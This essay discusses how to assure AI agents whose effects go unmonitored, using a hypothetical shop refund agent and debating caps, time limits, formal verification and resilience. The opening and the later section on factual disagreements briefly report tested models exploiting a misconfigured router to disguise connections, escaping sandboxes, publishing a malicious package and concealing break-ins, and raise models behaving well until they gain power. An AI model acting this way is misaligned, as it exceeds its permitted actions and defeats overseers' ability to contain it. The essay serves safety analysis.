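Even specialists can miss an open route. A security company helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture, but a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but the disguise let them skip that step. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's test environments and OpenAI's sandboxes had also turned out to have open routes.

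An agent often affects an unforeseen domain through a route that its designers left open on purpose. The refund agent has to talk to customers, and customers act on what it tells them. The shop could narrow this route by limiting the agent to 40 replies approved by a heating engineer. The designers would then know everything the agent could say without monitoring anyone's home.

If the agent could send only approved replies, it would be less useful and could still choose the wrong one. "You can keep using the item until the replacement arrives" is good advice for a lamp with a scratched base but unsafe for a heater with a scorched plug. An approved reply can also become dangerous later, for example when a manufacturer discovers that one of its heaters can overheat.

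### Limits on scale and reversibility

A cap on use requires less knowledge because it limits harm whatever the cause. With 3% coverage, a winter without a reported fire could not rule out 100 fires. If the agent answered at most ten heater questions a month and passed the rest to an employee, it could advise no more than 30 customers about heaters that winter, whether or not anyone reported a fire.

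That cap would not help if the agent gave dangerous advice about cots, a topic nobody had thought to limit. Capping the total number of conversations would cover every topic, including cots, but an agent limited to ten conversations a month would be pointless. A broad cap protects against unforeseen harms only by restricting harmless uses just as much.

The cap also assumes that harm doesn't spread beyond the uses it counts. A customer might post the heater advice on a forum where thousands read it, or a single fire might spread through a block of flats. Claude Mythos 5 published one malicious package during its test, and 15 real systems ran it.

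Reversibility limits harm only if someone notices the problem in time, so it sets no limit in an unmonitored domain. For example, a three-day delay on refunds gives an employee time to cancel a fraudulent one, but it only postpones the loss if nobody checks.

A time limit avoids this problem if the system stops by default. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system could run for a fixed period, then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The shop could set its agent to stop on 31 March unless the engineers renew their approval. This would limit how many people the agent could mislead before then, even if no alarm sounded. Some systems need a safe way to stop, since switching off a self-driving car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

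### Formal guarantees

Time limits are a small part of what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They mainly argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the input that makes it fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

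"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as an AI combined with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

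For the shop's refunds, the specification could be that total refunds on an order never exceed its price. The world model would describe how payment requests change each order's balance. A proof covering every possible sequence of requests would have ruled out refunding more than the order's $950 price, even if the engineers had never thought of a fraudster splitting the claims. But a specification that covered only single payments would have missed the split claims, as the shop's original tests did.

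The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will do so in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If each of the agent's 48,000 conversations a year is a step, the guaranteed probability for the year is 95% when *ε* is one in a million, but only 62% when *ε* is one in 100,000. The shop has no data on heater advice that would help it choose between these values.

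The definition also requires the world model to cover every potential effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Unmonitored domains make this difficult, because people who never thought of an effect will leave it out of both the model and their monitoring. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm can depend on all kinds of facts. As an alternative, they consider requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would not guard against an agent that wrongly believes a heater is safe.

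In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson also doubts that such methods will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

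One of supporters' answers is that a world model can include uncertainty. Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact, for instance by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This helps with quantities the modeller has included, but a model of payments and messages doesn't include the possibility of a plug overheating. If the model allowed for anything that might happen in a customer's home, the verifier could approve almost none of the agent's replies.

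Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans. This is a reasonable answer when the danger comes from an AI that plans well, but it does not apply to accidents, because the refund agent can cause a fire without understanding kitchens. Their most general reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and they at least write theirs down. That makes mistakes easier for others to find, but a reader who also has not thought of heaters will not notice that they are missing.

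Ammann concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. It suits electricity grids and supply chains better, because people understand the underlying science and these systems do not behave chaotically.

The dispute over DNA synthesis machines suggests a possible compromise. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Ammann's post that the machine only needs to refuse any sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then only have to show that the machine follows the list, which biologists would vouch for. The shop could likewise prove that its agent sends only approved replies, and rely on the heating engineer to vouch for the replies themselves.

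ARIA, a British research funding agency, has been trying to make such guarantees practical. It originally hoped its programme would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, says timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it also stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to find, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

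### Anticipation or resilience

The argument over whether to prevent harm in advance or learn from it is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. The essay *Carrying the Fire* recounts that Wildavsky also called this "trial without error". Resilience means learning from errors and recovering stronger than before. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because taking risks can make life safer and avoiding change has its own dangers.

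The American think tank AEI (2024) used Wildavsky's argument to oppose SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. AEI objected to the belief that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) accepts an exception for systems in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. In such systems, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

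The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree with earlier authors that approaches based on assessing risks in advance suit AI poorly, because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment. They also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events or precise models to derive them from.

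They count a good deal of preparation as part of resilience. They recommend early-warning systems, adverse-event reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against known risks. Much of this would help people notice harm, so it would also improve the evidence for updating safety cases.

Some resilience measures work without evidence linking the harm to the agent. A smoke alarm in a customer's kitchen can save a family even if nobody connects the fire with the shop's refund agent, and it also protects them from fires caused by candles or bad wiring. Where nobody monitors the agent's effects, general protection like this may therefore do more good than revising the agent's safety case, although the shop cannot count on every customer having an alarm.

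Those who want assurance before deployment emphasise irreversible harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experts who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, after which developers could not fix the problem in a later version. They want the developer of a sufficiently capable system to carry the burden of showing that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building oversight institutions before transformative AI exists, because the work will take years.

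David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why late control is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma. One of the book's examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

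In the first month, the shop could drop the refund agent in an afternoon. Two years later, it may have laid off its customer-service staff and rebuilt its ordering system around the agent. The dilemma is worse in an unmonitored domain than Collingridge described, because the shop comes to depend more on the agent without learning about the fires.

The dilemma gives each camp an argument. Effects are hard to foresee, which is a reason not to set detailed rules in advance, but changing course later is also hard, which is a reason not to wait. Collingridge favoured choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For example, the shop could keep a few employees who know how to handle refunds by hand, so that it could realistically switch off the agent.

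### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute depends on whether smaller failures will come first and whether people will notice them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They write that people would immediately shut down and redesign a robot that broke the law to fetch paperclips faster. The agent incidents of 2026 support them in part, since the agents misbehaved during tests and developers changed their safeguards. But Anthropic took months to discover some of its break-ins, so it could not respond to them immediately. If a model behaves well until it has more power, early use may not reveal the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can deal with such deception as an engineering problem, partly by using AI to detect it.

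The sides also disagree about how likely an irreversible catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle whether it is. Their critics think the slow pace of AI's effects so far is weak evidence about what comes next. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI may well have gradual effects at first and still not be a normal technology, though its author thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right for other reasons.

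Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that government limits on what companies may release would gain only a few months, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that such limits would be justified because AI can develop dangerous abilities unknown even to its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, though they admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

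That objection applies to limits on who can have a powerful model, but much less to limits that an operator places on its own system. The shop's payment account will still cap its losses next year, no matter how many other companies use better models.

The doubts about probability estimates also affect some limits more than others. Someone must eventually judge how likely an inability argument, or a proof that allows for errors in its world model, is to be wrong. A cap on the size of a loss requires good reason to believe that the cap will hold, but not a forecast of how often fraudsters will succeed. People who disagree completely about the probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore agree on a limit like the shop's $20,000 account.
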